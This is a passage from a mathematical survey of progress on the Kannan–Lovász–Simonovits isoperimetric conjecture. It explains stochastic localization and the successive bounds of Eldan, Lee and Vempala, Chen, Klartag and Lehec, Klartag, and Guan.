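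∫₀ᵗ ‖A_s‖ ds.

Lee and Vempala require this integral to be at most 1/64. A Brownian motion run for time 1/64 has standard deviation 1/8, so it must move two standard deviations to take g_t from 1/2 to 1/4 or 3/4. The probability that it ever does so in that time is less than 1/10.

Suppose that the integral up to time T is at most 1/64 with probability at least 3/4. Then μ_T(S) lies between 1/4 and 3/4 with probability at least 0.65, so μ⁺(S) is at least a constant times √T. This holds for every set of measure one half, and hence

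ψ_μ ≤ C/√T.

The problem is now to find how long the norm of the covariance matrix A_t stays bounded by a constant. The conjecture would follow if, for every isotropic log-concave measure, ‖A_t‖ stayed below 2 up to a time independent of the dimension. This bound holds for the standard Gaussian, since A_t = Id/(1 + t) shrinks as t grows.

### The equation for A_t and the parameter κ_n

For any function F, integrating against the equation for p_t gives

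d∫F dμ_t = ⟨∫F(x)(x − a_t) dμ_t, dB_t⟩.

Taking F(x) = x gives da_t = A_t dB_t, so the barycentre moves fastest in the directions in which the measure is widest. For the covariance, write A_t as the average of x⊗x minus a_t⊗a_t, where x⊗x is the matrix with entries x_i x_j. The average of x⊗x changes only through the random increments. The change in a_t⊗a_t also includes the product of two increments of a_t, which by the rules of stochastic calculus contributes A_t² dt. After cancellation, the result is

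dA_t = Σ_i H_i dB_i − A_t² dt, where H_i = ∫(x − a_t)_i (x − a_t)⊗(x − a_t) dμ_t.

The term −A_t² dt can only reduce the covariance. The random term, whose coefficients H_i are the third moments of μ_t, can increase it. If the initial measure is symmetric about the origin, these coefficients start at zero but generally do not stay there, because the random factor e^(⟨θ_t,x⟩) breaks the symmetry.

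The third-moment parameter measures the largest possible size of these coefficients in isotropic position:

κ_n = sup over μ and θ of ‖E[⟨X,θ⟩ X⊗X]‖_HS,

where X is an isotropic log-concave vector in dimension n and θ is a unit vector. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm ‖M‖_HS of a matrix M is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Eldan introduced the parameter and called it K_n. The sum of the matrices H_i² determines how fast the random term makes powers of A_t grow, and κ_n bounds it. For any unit vector u,

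⟨(Σ_i H_i²)u, u⟩ = ‖Σ_i u_i H_i‖²_HS ≤ κ_n² when μ_t is isotropic.

The equality holds because the third moment is symmetric in its three indices. If μ_t is not isotropic, a linear change of coordinates gives the same bound multiplied by ‖A_t‖³.

κ_n is hard to bound because it is defined with the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Every eigenvalue of E[⟨X,θ⟩ X⊗X] is at most a universal constant in absolute value, because all moments of a one-dimensional log-concave variable are comparable. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all n eigenvalues, so this argument gives only κ_n ≤ C√n.

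If the KLS conjecture holds, κ_n is bounded. Put M = E[⟨X,θ⟩ X⊗X]. Then

‖M‖²_HS = E[⟨X,θ⟩⟨MX,X⟩] ≤ √Var⟨MX,X⟩ ≤ √(4C_P) · ‖M‖_HS,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then the Poincaré inequality. Dividing by ‖M‖_HS gives ‖M‖_HS ≤ 2√C_P. This uses the Poincaré inequality only for a quadratic function, so bounding κ_n requires much less than the full conjecture.

In a product of n centred exponential distributions, each coordinate has third moment 2, so for a coordinate direction the matrix has a single nonzero entry, equal to 2, and κ_n ≥ 2. The covariance matrix stays diagonal, and at time zero its entries follow dA_ii = 2dB_i − dt. After a short time t each entry has moved by about 2√t, but the largest of the n independent entries has risen by roughly 2√(2t log n). The norm ‖A_t‖ thus stays bounded only up to a time of order 1/log n. Klartag and Lehec prove that at time 1/log n its expected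 value is at least a constant times log n. The argument above therefore cannot, on its own, give a bound better than √(log n). The example is still consistent with the conjecture, because the Poincaré constant of this measure is 4 in every dimension.

### Thin shell implies KLS up to logarithms

Let σ_n be the largest value of the square root of E(|X| − √n)² over isotropic log-concave vectors X in dimension n. Eldan's theorem is

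ψ_n ≤ C · √(log n · Σ_{k=1}^n σ_k²/k).

If σ_k is at most of order k^s for some fixed s > 0, the sum is at most of order n^(2s), so ψ_n is at most of order n^s · √(log n). If the thin-shell conjecture holds, the σ_k are bounded, so the sum is of order log n and ψ_n ≤ C log n.

The best thin-shell estimate at the time was Guédon and Milman's, σ_n ≤ Cn^(1/3). With it, Eldan's theorem gave

ψ_n ≤ C · n^(1/3) · √(log n), or C_P ≤ C · n^(2/3) · log n.

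The previous exponent was 5/12. Under Eldan's theorem, a thin-shell exponent s gives the same exponent for ψ_n, whereas Bobkov's inequality gives 1/4 + s/2. Unlike Bobkov's inequality, which applies to each measure separately, Eldan's theorem compares the worst cases in the two problems, so a thin-shell estimate for one particular body is not enough to apply the theorem.

The proof has two steps, with κ_n as the link:

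κ_n ≤ C · √(Σ_{k=1}^n σ_k²/k) and ψ_n ≤ C · κ_n · √(log n).

For the first inequality, fix θ and consider again the matrix M = E[⟨X,θ⟩ X⊗X]. Let P be the projection onto the span of the eigenvectors for its k largest positive eigenvalues. The sum of these eigenvalues is E[⟨X,θ⟩|PX|²]. Since ⟨X,θ⟩ has mean zero, subtracting the constant k from |PX|² does not change this expectation, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by the standard deviation of |PX|². PX is isotropic and log-concave in dimension k, so this standard deviation is at most C√k · σ_k. The k-th largest eigenvalue is at most the average of the first k, and hence at most Cσ_k/√k. The same bound holds for the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues, and summing the squares of all the eigenvalues gives the first inequality.

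The thin-shell estimate controls an entire matrix because it applies to X and to every projection of X. Eldan suspected that κ_n ≤ Cσ_n, without the sum over lower dimensions, but could not prove it.

Eldan also showed that κ_n is at most a constant times the isoperimetric constant obtained by considering only ellipsoids instead of all sets. Combined with the second inequality, this means that the worst cut in the KLS problem is worse than the worst ellipsoid by at most a factor of order √(log n).

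### Eldan's original version

Eldan proved the second inequality with a process that adjusts its steps to the current shape of the measure:

dp_t(x) = p_t(x) · ⟨x − a_t, A_t^(−1/2) dB_t⟩.

The Gaussian factor is now exp(⟨c_t, x⟩ − ½⟨Q_t x, x⟩), where c_t is a random vector and the matrix Q_t grows at the rate A_t^(−1), the inverse of the covariance of μ_t. Q_t therefore grows more slowly in directions where μ_t is wide. If a linear change of coordinates makes μ_t isotropic at some moment, the process continues from there exactly as it would from a new isotropic measure at time zero. For the standard Gaussian, the covariance at time t is e^(−t) Id, compared with Id/(1 + t) in the simpler version.

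With this steering, the measure of a set changes at a bounded rate whatever the covariance is. Eldan's calculation gives E[(μ_t(S) − 1/2)²] ≤ t for a set S that starts with measure one half, so S stays balanced for a time that does not depend on n. But the strength of the Gaussian factor is random, so the proof has to show that it grows fast enough. In Lee and Vempala's version, the strength is exactly t, but keeping the set balanced requires proof. Both proofs need an upper bound on ‖A_t‖.

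The norm ‖A_t‖ is awkward to track directly because the largest eigenvalue is not a smooth function of the matrix when eigenvalues coincide. Eldan instead tracked Tr(A_t^p) for an integer p close to log n. The p-th root of this trace lies between ‖A_t‖ and n^(1/p)‖A_t‖, and n^(1/p) is at most about e, so the root approximates the norm to within a constant factor.

At time zero, log Tr(A_t^p) equals log n. Its drift, the non-random part of its change, is at most p²κ_n² per unit of time, and the variance of its random part grows at a rate of at most Cp². Up to time 1/(κ_n² p), the drift therefore adds at most p, and the random part adds at most Cp except with probability e^(−10p). With p about log n, dividing by p shows that ‖A_t‖ stays below a constant up to a time of order 1/(κ_n² log n), except with probability about n^(−10).

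During this time Q_t grows at least at a constant rate in every direction, and it never shrinks afterwards. At a fixed later time, the set S is still balanced and the Gaussian factor has width at most Cκ_n√(log n) in every direction. The isoperimetric inequality for measures with such a factor then gives ψ_n ≤ Cκ_n√(log n). The simpler process gives the same bound because its covariance also stays bounded up to a time of order 1/(κ_n² log n). Most later work used the simpler process, but Bizeul and colleagues, like Eldan, used the inverse covariance to control the process, in their case to bound cumulants (the covariance and its higher-order analogues) of all orders.

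### Lee and Vempala's bound

Lee and Vempala removed the thin-shell estimate from the argument. They followed Φ_t = Tr(A_t²), the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which equals n at time zero if μ is isotropic. Applying the rules of stochastic calculus to the equation for A_t gives

dΦ_t = 2Σ_i Tr(A_t H_i) dB_i − 2Tr(A_t³) dt + Σ_i Tr(H_i²) dt.

The term −2Tr(A_t³) is negative, and the proof drops it. The last sum could be bounded with κ_n, which at time zero gives at most nκ_n². Lee and Vempala instead write it as

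Σ_i Tr(H_i²) = E[⟨x − a_t, y − a_t⟩³],

where x and y are independent random points with distribution μ_t. For fixed x, the inner product is a one-dimensional log-concave variable, so its third moment is at most a constant times the 3/2 power of its variance. The same fact, applied to the average over x, gives

E|⟨x − a_t, y − a_t⟩|³ ≤ C · Tr(A_t²)^(3/2) = C · Φ_t^(3/2).

At time zero this is Cn^(3/2), so the average of ‖H_i‖²_HS over the n coordinate directions is at most C√n. A typical H_i then has norm at most of order n^(1/4). At the time, the best bound on κ_n, which covers the worst direction, was of order n^(1/3). Averaging over directions therefore gave a better estimate than thin shell did, using only one-dimensional facts about moments.

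Without the random term, the inequality dΦ_t/dt ≤ CΦ_t^(3/2) is easy to solve. It implies that Φ_t^(−1/2) falls at a rate of at most C/2, so Φ_t needs a time of at least 1/(C√Φ_0) to grow from Φ_0 to 4Φ_0. The random term has size at most CΦ_t^(5/4), so over a time t it contributes about Φ_t^(5/4)√t. At a time of order 1/√Φ_0 this is again of order Φ_0. To treat the two effects together, Lee and Vempala apply the rules of stochastic calculus to −1/√(Φ_t + Φ_0), whose drift is bounded by a constant. They conclude that with probability at least 0.99,

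Tr(A_t²) ≤ 8 · Tr(A_0²) for all t up to c/√Tr(A_0²).

In isotropic position this time is c/√n. Until then ‖A_t‖ ≤ √Φ_t ≤ √(8n), so the integral of ‖A_s‖ up to time T is at most √(8n) · T. It is below 1/64 if T is a small enough multiple of n^(−1/2). The scheme then gives

ψ_n ≤ C · n^(1/4), or C_P ≤ C · √n.

For n = 10,000, the trace Φ_t starts at 10,000. Leaving out constants, its drift is at most 10,000^(3/2) = 1,000,000 per unit of time, so it adds at most about 10,000 by time 1/100. The random term has size at most 10,000^(5/4) = 100,000 and contributes about 100,000 · √(1/100) = 10,000 over the same time. Φ_t therefore stays under control for a time of order 1/100. While Φ_t is below 80,000, the norm ‖A_t‖ is below 283, and the balance condition requires T ≤ 1/(64 · 283), about 1/18,100. The constant c in the time limit may force T to be smaller. With T = 1/18,100, 1/√T is about 135,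 which is 13.5 times n^(1/4) = 10.

The table compares the bounds on ψ_n up to 2017, using natural logarithms and setting every unspecified constant to 1. The true constants differ, so only the growth with n is meaningful.

| Bound on ψ_n | Due to | n = 10,000 | n = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(1/2) | Kannan and colleagues | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| n^(5/12) | Guédon and Milman, with Bobkov's inequality | 46 | 100,000 |
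| n^(1/3) · √(log n) | Eldan, with Guédon and Milman's estimate | 65 | 53,000 |
| n^(1/4) | Lee and Vempala | 10 | 1,000 |

With these constants, Eldan's bound is larger than n^(5/12) in dimension 10,000, because its logarithm outweighs its better exponent. It becomes smaller than n^(5/12) at about n = 24 million.

For a log-concave measure μ with any covariance matrix A, Lee and Vempala's theorem is

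ψ_μ ≤ C · Tr(A²)^(1/4).

The 1995 theorem gives ψ_μ ≤ C · Tr(A)^(1/2), and the conjecture is that ψ_μ ≤ C · ‖A‖^(1/2). The 1995 bound uses the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix A, Lee and Vempala's bound uses the square root of the sum of their squares, and the conjectured bound uses the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/n, the sum is about log n, the square root of the sum of squares stays below 1.29 in every dimension, and the largest eigenvalue is 1. Lee and Vempala's theorem therefore already proves the conjectured bound for all log-concave measures with these eigenvalues. The square root of the sum of squares differs most from the largest eigenvalue in the isotropic case, where all n eigenvalues are equal.

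### Random walks and concentration

The ball walk needs on the order of n²ψ_n² steps in an isotropic convex body, up to logarithmic factors, if it starts from a distribution already fairly close to uniform. The new bound reduced this from about n^(2.67) to n^(2.5). A constant bound on ψ_n would give n², which is the best possible order because the walk needs that many steps in a cube.

Lee and Vempala also used the process to study concentration. For an isotropic log-concave measure and a 1-Lipschitz function g, they proved

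P(|g(X) − E g(X)| ≥ t) ≤ exp(−c · t²/(t + √n)).

For t ≥ √n, the exponent is at least a constant times t, the rate the KLS conjecture predicts. The bound on ψ_n alone gives only an exponent of order t/n^(1/4). For n = 10,000 and t = 100, the exponents are 50 and 10, up to constant factors. When g(x) = |x|, the inequality gives a new proof of a theorem by Grigoris Paouris on how rarely |X| is much larger than √n.

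This result rests on a bound for sets of measure much smaller than one half. To prove it, Lee and Vempala needed a finer estimate of the covariance A_t. They replaced Tr(A_t²) with a function that gives far more weight to the largest eigenvalues, and showed that for an isotropic measure ‖A_t‖ stays below 2 with high probability up to a time of order n^(−1/2). The proof of the n^(1/4) theorem used √(8n) as the bound on ‖A_t‖, which is about 283 in dimension 10,000.

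The finer estimate holds only up to a time of the same order, so it does not improve the bound on ψ_n. It does show that the measure of a set with μ(S) = 1/2 has barely changed by then, because the integral of ‖A_s‖ is at most of order n^(−1/2), far below the permitted 1/64 when n is large. The balance condition would allow the process to run much longer. The exponent 1/4 came from the lack of any control over A_t after time n^(−1/2), and Yuansi Chen's 2020 refinement extended that control to much later times.

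## From n^(1/4) to the square root of log n, 2020 to 2023

In *An Almost Constant Lower Bound of the Isoperimetric Coefficient* (2020), Chen proved that ψ_n grows more slowly than every positive power of n by controlling the covariance matrix A_t for longer than Lee and Vempala had. Less than three years later the bound was √(log n). The last improvement came from a new inequality for strongly log-concave measures, and the proof of that inequality uses no random process.

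### Chen's self-improving bound

In place of Tr(A_t²), Chen tracked

Γ_t = Tr(A_t^q)

for an integer q ≥ 3. The q-th root of Γ_t estimates ‖A_t‖, more closely for larger q, and Eldan had used an exponent near log n. Chen's q depends on the bound on ψ_n that is already known. If ψ_k ≤ αk^β for every dimension k ≤ n, then q is 1/β, rounded up, plus 1. For the 1995 bound, β = 1/2 and q = 3.

Chen bounds the drift of Γ_t, the non-random part of its change, in two ways:

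drift ≤ C q² α² · log n · n^(2β−1/q) · Γ_t^(1+1/q), and drift ≤ (2q²/t) · Γ_t.

The drift depends on the third moments of μ_t, which are controlled by a Poincaré inequality for quadratic functions, as in the proof that κ_n ≤ 2√C_P. For the first bound, Chen gets this inequality from the known estimate of ψ. A quadratic function built from a projection of rank r depends on at most 2r directions, so the estimate for dimension 2r applies to it. This is why the hypothesis covers every k ≤ n.

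The second bound was new. At time t the measure μ_t is t-strongly log-concave, so its Poincaré constant is at most 1/t, whatever ψ_n is. Let x and y be independent random points of μ_t, measured from its barycentre, and put T = E[⟨x, A_t^(q−2) y⟩⟨x,y⟩²]. The drift is at most q²T/2. Applying the Poincaré inequality to quadratic functions and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

T ≤ (2/√t) · √Tr(A_t^q) · √T.

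Dividing by √T and squaring gives T ≤ (4/t) · Tr(A_t^q), which is the second bound. One step of this argument fails when q is less than 3.

Near time zero the second bound is useless, because 1/t is infinite there. The first bound keeps Γ_t^(1/q) below 3n^(1/q), with probability at least 7/10, up to the time

T₁ = c / (q α² n^(2β) log n).

After T₁ the second bound takes over. It implies that the average of Γ_t^(1/q) grows by a factor of at most (t/T₁)^(2q). If the process runs n^(β/(4q)) times as long, the estimate of the norm therefore rises by a factor of at most n^(β/2). There is room for this in the balance condition, which requires the integral of ‖A_s‖ to stay below 1/64. At T₁ the integral is at most of order n^(−β). Chen stops at a time T₂ of order n^(β/(4q)) · T₁, and the inequality ψ_n ≤ C/√T₂ becomes

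ψ_n ≤ C α · √(q log n) · n^(β − β/(8q)).

The exponent of n is now smaller than β, at the price of a factor of order √(log n). The new bound can serve as the hypothesis for another round. Starting from β = 1/2 and q = 3, the first round lowers the exponent to 23/48, or about 0.479. Since q ≤ 2/β, each round lowers β by at least β²/16, so 1/β rises by at least 1/16. It takes about thirty rounds to get from the 1995 exponent to Lee and Vempala's 1/4, and the argument can continue from there without limit. Chen's theorem is that, for every integer ℓ ≥ 1,

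ψ_n ≤ [cℓ(log n + 1)]^(ℓ/2) · n^(16/ℓ).

For any ε > 0, a fixed ℓ larger than 16/ε makes the right-hand side smaller than n^ε once n is large enough. This is why the bound grows more slowly than any power of n. The best ℓ depends on n, because every round adds logarithms. Taking ℓ close to √(log n / log log n) balances the two factors and gives

ψ_n ≤ n^(c√(log log n / log n)) = exp(c√(log n · log log n)).

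Chen states both results for the reciprocal of ψ_n. Letwin later gives the second with log log n outside the square root, which makes the bound slightly weaker, and *Randomstrasse101* (2026), a collection of open problems, omits the constant c. The exponent of n tends to zero slowly. With c = 1, it falls below 1/4 only once n reaches about 10^29.

For decades, the best bound for the slicing problem had been of order n^(1/4), up to a logarithm. Chen's theorem improved it to the same sub-polynomial expression. It also reduced the ball walk's step count to n^(2+ε), for any ε > 0, when the walk starts from a distribution already fairly close to uniform.

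### The first power of a logarithm

Chen's bound still grows faster than any power of log n. The growth factor (t/T₁)^(2q) becomes worse as q increases, and q has to increase as β falls. Klartag and Lehec (2022), in *Bourgain's slicing problem and KLS isoperimetry up to polylog*, avoided large q by bounding the thin-shell width σ_n first and then applying Eldan's theorem that ψ_n ≤ Cσ_n log n. For this they needed only the barycentre a_t of μ_t, which satisfies

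(d/dt) E|a_t|² = E Tr(A_t²).

The eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator of μ link the barycentre to the thin shell. Klartag had earlier proved an inequality that bounds the variance of a function whose partial derivatives have mean zero. To compute the bound, one expands each derivative in eigenfunctions, divides each squared coefficient by the corresponding eigenvalue, and adds the results. The partial derivatives of |x|² are the functions 2x_i, so Var(|X|²) can be much larger than n only if the coordinate functions x_i have substantial weight on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

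Such eigenfunctions vary slowly, so one can still estimate their values fairly well from a noisy observation of X. When stochastic localization is described as such an observation, a_t is the average of X given the observation at time t. If the coordinates have much weight on small eigenvalues, E|a_t|² must already be large at an early time, when the noise is strong. Klartag and Lehec quantify this by proving that the weight below an eigenvalue λ, averaged over the coordinates, is at most a constant times (E|a_t|²/n + λ/t) for every t.

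It remains to show that the barycentre cannot move that far so soon. Eldan's analysis keeps E Tr(A_t²) below Cn up to the time t₁ = c/(κ_n² log n). For later times, Klartag and Lehec prove

E Tr(A_t²) ≤ (t/t₁)³ · E Tr(A_{t₁}²).

This is the analogue of Chen's growth estimate for q = 2, and they could not derive it from Chen's argument. Their proof shows that, for independent random points x and y of a t-strongly log-concave measure with mean zero and covariance A,

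E⟨x,y⟩³ ≤ (γ/t) · Tr(A²), with γ = 3.

The left-hand side bounds the rate at which Tr(A_t²) grows on average, so γ becomes the exponent of t/t₁.

Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala (2022), in *A Slightly Improved Bound for the KLS Constant*, show how γ determines the final power of the logarithm. Comparing the two estimates of E|a_t|² for the measure with the worst thin shell gives

σ_n² ≤ C · σ_n^(−2γ−2) · ψ_n² · t₁^(−γ).

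By Eldan's inequalities, both ψ_n² and 1/t₁ are at most Cσ_n² log² n. After substitution the powers of σ_n on the right cancel, which leaves σ_n ≤ C log^(γ+1) n. With γ = 3 this is log⁴ n, and Eldan's theorem adds one more logarithm:

ψ_n ≤ C log⁵ n, or C_P ≤ C log¹⁰ n.

Jambulapati and colleagues first lowered γ to 2√2, or about 2.83. They wrote the random point x as the end of a path driven by Eldan's original process, in which the average covariance decays at an exactly known rate. On its own this would reduce the exponent for ψ_n from 5 to about 4.83. The larger saving came from the period between t₁ and roughly 1/κ_n². They proved that γ can be replaced by a much smaller number whenever Tr(A³) is much smaller than Tr(A²)/t, and that A_t satisfies this condition during most of that period. The result is

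ψ_n ≤ C log^3.2226 n.

A computer search suggested that the best γ in dimension one is about 0.37, so the true growth could be much slower than their estimate. Much of the remaining exponent came from Eldan's conversions between σ_n, κ_n and ψ_n. If those three quantities were equal up to constants, the same method would give σ_n ≤ C log^0.6476 n. Lehec later obtained the exponent 3.082 for ψ_n in unpublished work.

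### The improved Lichnerowicz inequality

All these arguments used the fact that a t-strongly log-concave measure has C_P ≤ 1/t. This is often called the log-concave Lichnerowicz inequality, after André Lichnerowicz's work on curved spaces. Klartag (2023), in *Logarithmic bounds for isoperimetry and slices of convex sets*, replaced it with

C_P(μ) ≤ √(‖Cov(μ)‖ / t).

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the classical bound 1/t and ‖Cov(μ)‖, the value the KLS conjecture predicts for C_P(μ) up to a constant. It is never worse than 1/t, because ‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ 1/t. All three quantities are equal for a Gaussian with variance 1/t in its widest direction. *Stability of Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality* (2024) contains a partial converse, in which near-equality implies that the measure is close to a product with a Gaussian factor.

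Klartag's inequality is much stronger than the classical one when t is small. One example is the probability density on the isotropic cube proportional to e^(−t|x|²/2), with t = 1/100. The classical inequality gives C_P ≤ 100. The variance in each direction is at most 1, so Klartag's inequality gives C_P ≤ 10. The true value is at most 1.22, the constant of the uniform density on the cube.

For the proof, let μ have density e^(−V). An approximation argument allows V to be smooth, with bounded second derivatives. The Laplace operator of μ is Lu = Δu − ⟨∇V,∇u⟩, and integration by parts gives ∫(Lu)v dμ = −∫⟨∇u,∇v⟩ dμ. Let f be an eigenfunction for the smallest positive eigenvalue λ = 1/C_P, so that Lf = −λf, and normalize it so that ∫f² dμ = 1. Then ∫f dμ = 0 and ∫|∇f|² dμ = λ. The Bochner formula, which follows from two integrations by parts, is

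∫(Lf)² dμ = ∫⟨(∇²V)∇f, ∇f⟩ dμ + ∫‖∇²f‖²_HS dμ.

The left-hand side equals λ². Strong log-concavity means ∇²V ≥ t·Id, so the first term on the right is at least tλ. Dropping the second term gives λ² ≥ tλ, which is the classical inequality C_P ≤ 1/t.

Klartag keeps the second term and applies the Poincaré inequality for μ to each partial derivative of f. The sum of the variances of these derivatives is ∫|∇f|² dμ − |∫∇f dμ|², so

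∫‖∇²f‖²_HS dμ ≥ λ · (λ − |∫∇f dμ|²).

Substituting this into the Bochner formula, the two terms λ² cancel, and what remains is

|∫∇f dμ|² ≥ t.

The gradient of f therefore does not average out to zero, and Klartag says that f has a preferred direction. Let θ be the unit vector in the direction of the average gradient. Integrating by parts against the linear function ⟨x,θ⟩ gives

|∫∇f dμ| = λ · ∫ f(x)⟨x,θ⟩ dμ ≤ λ · √‖Cov(μ)‖,

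where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Combining the two estimates gives t ≤ λ²‖Cov(μ)‖, which is the theorem.

The same calculation would prove the KLS conjecture for μ if |∫∇f dμ|² were at least a constant fraction of ∫|∇f|² dμ = λ, since the last step would then give λ‖Cov(μ)‖ ≥ c. But the proof only shows that |∫∇f dμ|² is at least t, which may be far smaller than λ. Klartag also found it counter-intuitive that the estimates improve when f has little correlation with linear functions. The conjecture says that linear functions are nearly the worst case, so a strong correlation ought to help.

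### From the localized measure back to the original

The inequality says nothing useful about a general log-concave measure, for which t = 0. Stochastic localization supplies the missing Gaussian factor, since μ_t is t-strongly log-concave. Klartag then has to show that a bound on C_P(μ_t) implies one on C_P(μ). For every function f with finite variance,

Var_μ(f) ≤ (2 + t·C_P(μ)) · E Var_{μ_t}(f).

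On average, the localized measures keep a constant fraction of the variance of any function f up to a time of order 1/C_P(μ). The rest is the variance of ∫f dμ_t, a random number that depends only on the tilt vector θ_t. The tilt has the same distribution as tX plus a Gaussian vector of variance t in each direction, so its Poincaré constant is at most t²C_P(μ) + t. The slope of ∫f dμ_t as a function of the tilt is at most √(‖A_t‖ · Var_{μ_t}(f)), and ‖A_t‖ ≤ 1/t. The Poincaré inequality for θ_t then bounds the variance of ∫f dμ_t by (1 + t·C_P(μ)) · E Var_{μ_t}(f).

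By Milman's theorem, some 1-Lipschitz function has variance at least c·C_P(μ). Applying the comparison to this function, and then the improved inequality to μ_t, gives

C_P(μ) ≤ C · E C_P(μ_t) ≤ C · E√‖A_t‖ / √t for t ≤ 1/C_P(μ).

For isotropic μ, Eldan's method keeps the average of ‖A_t‖ below a constant up to the time t₀ = c/(κ_n² log n). Setting t = t₀ gives

C_P(μ) ≤ C · κ_n · √(log n).

If t₀ is later than 1/C_P(μ), stopping at 1/C_P(μ) gives C_P(μ) ≤ C√C_P(μ), so C_P(μ) is bounded by a constant and the inequality still holds. Klartag does not state the bound in this form, but Letwin points out that it follows from the inequalities in Klartag's paper.

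Now write C* for the largest Poincaré constant of an isotropic log-concave measure in dimension n. Since κ_n ≤ 2√C*, the bound becomes C* ≤ C√(C* log n). Dividing by √C* and squaring gives

C_P ≤ C log n, or ψ_n ≤ C√(log n).

The same substitution gives no bound when applied to Eldan's inequality ψ_n ≤ Cκ_n√(log n). In terms of the Poincaré constant, the inequality is C* ≤ Cκ_n² log n, and substituting κ_n² ≤ 4C* gives only C* ≤ C·C* log n, which is trivially true. Klartag's inequality has κ_n in place of κ_n², so C* appears on the right under a square root.

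The table compares the bounds on ψ_n, with natural logarithms and every unspecified constant set to 1.

| Bound on ψ_n | Due to | n = 10^12 | n = 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(1/4) | Lee and Vempala | 1,000 | 10^25 |
| exp(√(log n · log log n)) | Chen | 14,000 | 2 × 10^15 |
| log^5 n | Klartag and Lehec | 16,000,000 | 6 × 10^11 |
| log^3.2226 n | Jambulapati and colleagues | 44,000 | 4 × 10^7 |
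| √(log n) | Klartag | 5.3 | 15 |

With these constants, the three bounds from 2020 to 2022 improve on n^(1/4) only in enormous dimensions. Klartag's bound is smaller than all of them in both columns. It also gave a bound of order √(log n) for the slicing problem and improved his earlier estimate for unconditional bodies.

In their lecture notes, Klartag and Lehec reach the same bound by using the improved inequality a second time, to bound the third moments that make A_t grow, instead of feeding the bound back into itself. The drift of the largest eigenvalue is then at most of order log n/√t while ‖A_t‖ ≤ 2. Its integral up to time t is at most of order √t · log n, so the norm stays bounded up to a time of order 1/log² n. Putting this time into C_P ≤ C/√t gives C_P ≤ C log n.

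The estimate of ‖A_t‖ has a further use. For an isotropic log-concave measure and a 1-Lipschitz function f with median zero, it gives

P(|f(X)| ≥ r) ≤ C · exp(−c · min(r, r²/log² n)).

Once r exceeds log² n, this is the exponential rate that the KLS conjecture predicts. The bound on C_P alone gives only an exponent of order r/√(log n).

Klartag describes this use of stochastic localization as relatively "soft", because its only role is to bound the covariance up to a certain time. He suggests that taking derivatives along the heat flow and analyzing third-moment tensors might replace it.

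### Why a logarithm survives

In the bound C_P ≤ Cκ_n√(log n), the factor κ_n reflects how strongly the third moments can drive the covariance, and the logarithm comes from controlling all n eigenvalues of A_t at once. Klartag and Lehec track the largest eigenvalue through the smooth function

h_β(A) = (1/β) · log Tr(e^(βA)),

which exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. The parameter β must therefore be at least of order log n for the error to stay bounded. But the second derivatives of h_β can be as large as β, and in stochastic calculus second derivatives contribute to the drift. While ‖A_t‖ ≤ 2, the drift is at most a constant times βκ_n². With β of order log n, it can move the largest eigenvalue by a constant amount in a time of order 1/(κ_n² log n).

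For a direction θ fixed in advance, the average of ⟨A_tθ,θ⟩ never exceeds its starting value of 1, because the only non-random term in the equation for A_t is −A_t². The norm of A_t is harder to bound because it is the variance in whichever direction is widest after the process has run.

This loss does occur for the product of n centred exponentials, where the average of ‖A_t‖ reaches order log n at time 1/log n. Viewing the process as a noisy observation explains the growth. Let Y be one exponential variable before centring, with density e^(−y) for y ≥ 0, and suppose we observe Y plus Gaussian noise of variance s = 1/t. Given the observed value z, Y has a Gaussian distribution with mean z − s and variance s, restricted to y ≥ 0. Usually z is much smaller than s, so the restriction leaves only a far tail of the Gaussian, which looks like an exponential distribution with variance about 1.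 But if z is at least s, at least half of the Gaussian remains, and the variance is of order s.

This happens whenever Y ≥ s and the noise is positive, which has probability e^(−s)/2. When s = log n, the probability is 1/(2n) for each coordinate, but the chance that it happens to at least one of the n independent coordinates is about 39%. In dimension one million, log n is about 13.8, so at time 1/13.8 the matrix A_t has an eigenvalue of order 13.8 with roughly that probability. When s is a sufficiently large multiple of log n, the event is so rare that the average of ‖A_t‖ stays bounded. Klartag and Lehec remark that the norm blows up at s = log n but is bounded at s = 10 log n.

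Klartag and Lehec regard the example as some evidence for the conjecture. If the conjecture holds, κ_n is bounded, and the general estimate implies that ‖A_t‖ stays bounded up to a time of order 1/log n. For the exponentials, ‖A_t‖ becomes large at a time of the same order, so the estimate would be sharp.

The example also means that this method cannot run the process past a time of order 1/log n. At that time, the bound C_P ≤ C/√t gives C_P ≤ C√(log n), or ψ_n ≤ C(log n)^(1/4). A bound on κ_n independent of the dimension would be enough to prove this estimate. Klartag and Lehec concluded that going below (log n)^(1/4) would require different arguments.

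## Slicing and thin shell are solved, and the bound falls to log^(1/4) n, 2024 to September 2026

In the example of the n exponentials, the largest eigenvalue of A_t reaches order log n by time 1/log n, but almost all the other eigenvalues are still close to 1. Guan (2024), in *A note on Bourgain's slicing problem*, proved that large eigenvalues are similarly rare for every isotropic log-concave measure:

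E Tr(A_t²) ≤ Cn for all t > 0.

The average squared eigenvalue therefore stays bounded even when the largest one does not. Klartag and Lehec's earlier estimate allowed this trace to grow like t³ after time 1/(κ_n² log n).

### Guan's bound and the slicing problem

To single out the large eigenvalues, Guan replaces the square of each eigenvalue r with a function f(r). Above a threshold r₀, which lies between 7/3 and 8/3, f is a multiple of r². Below the threshold it soon becomes e^(D(r − r₀)), so for large D the smaller eigenvalues contribute almost nothing. Let F_t be the sum of f over the eigenvalues of A_t. With the help of Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality, Guan shows that

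E F_t ≤ (t/t₀)^1000 · E F_{t₀} for t₀ ≤ t ≤ D^(−4).

The exponent is very large, but F_{t₀} is exponentially small in D if nearly all eigenvalues are below the threshold at time t₀. When D is a large multiple of log(1/t₀), F_t is still small at the end of the interval. Guan then restarts from that time with a smaller D, and after finitely many rounds reaches a time that does not depend on n.

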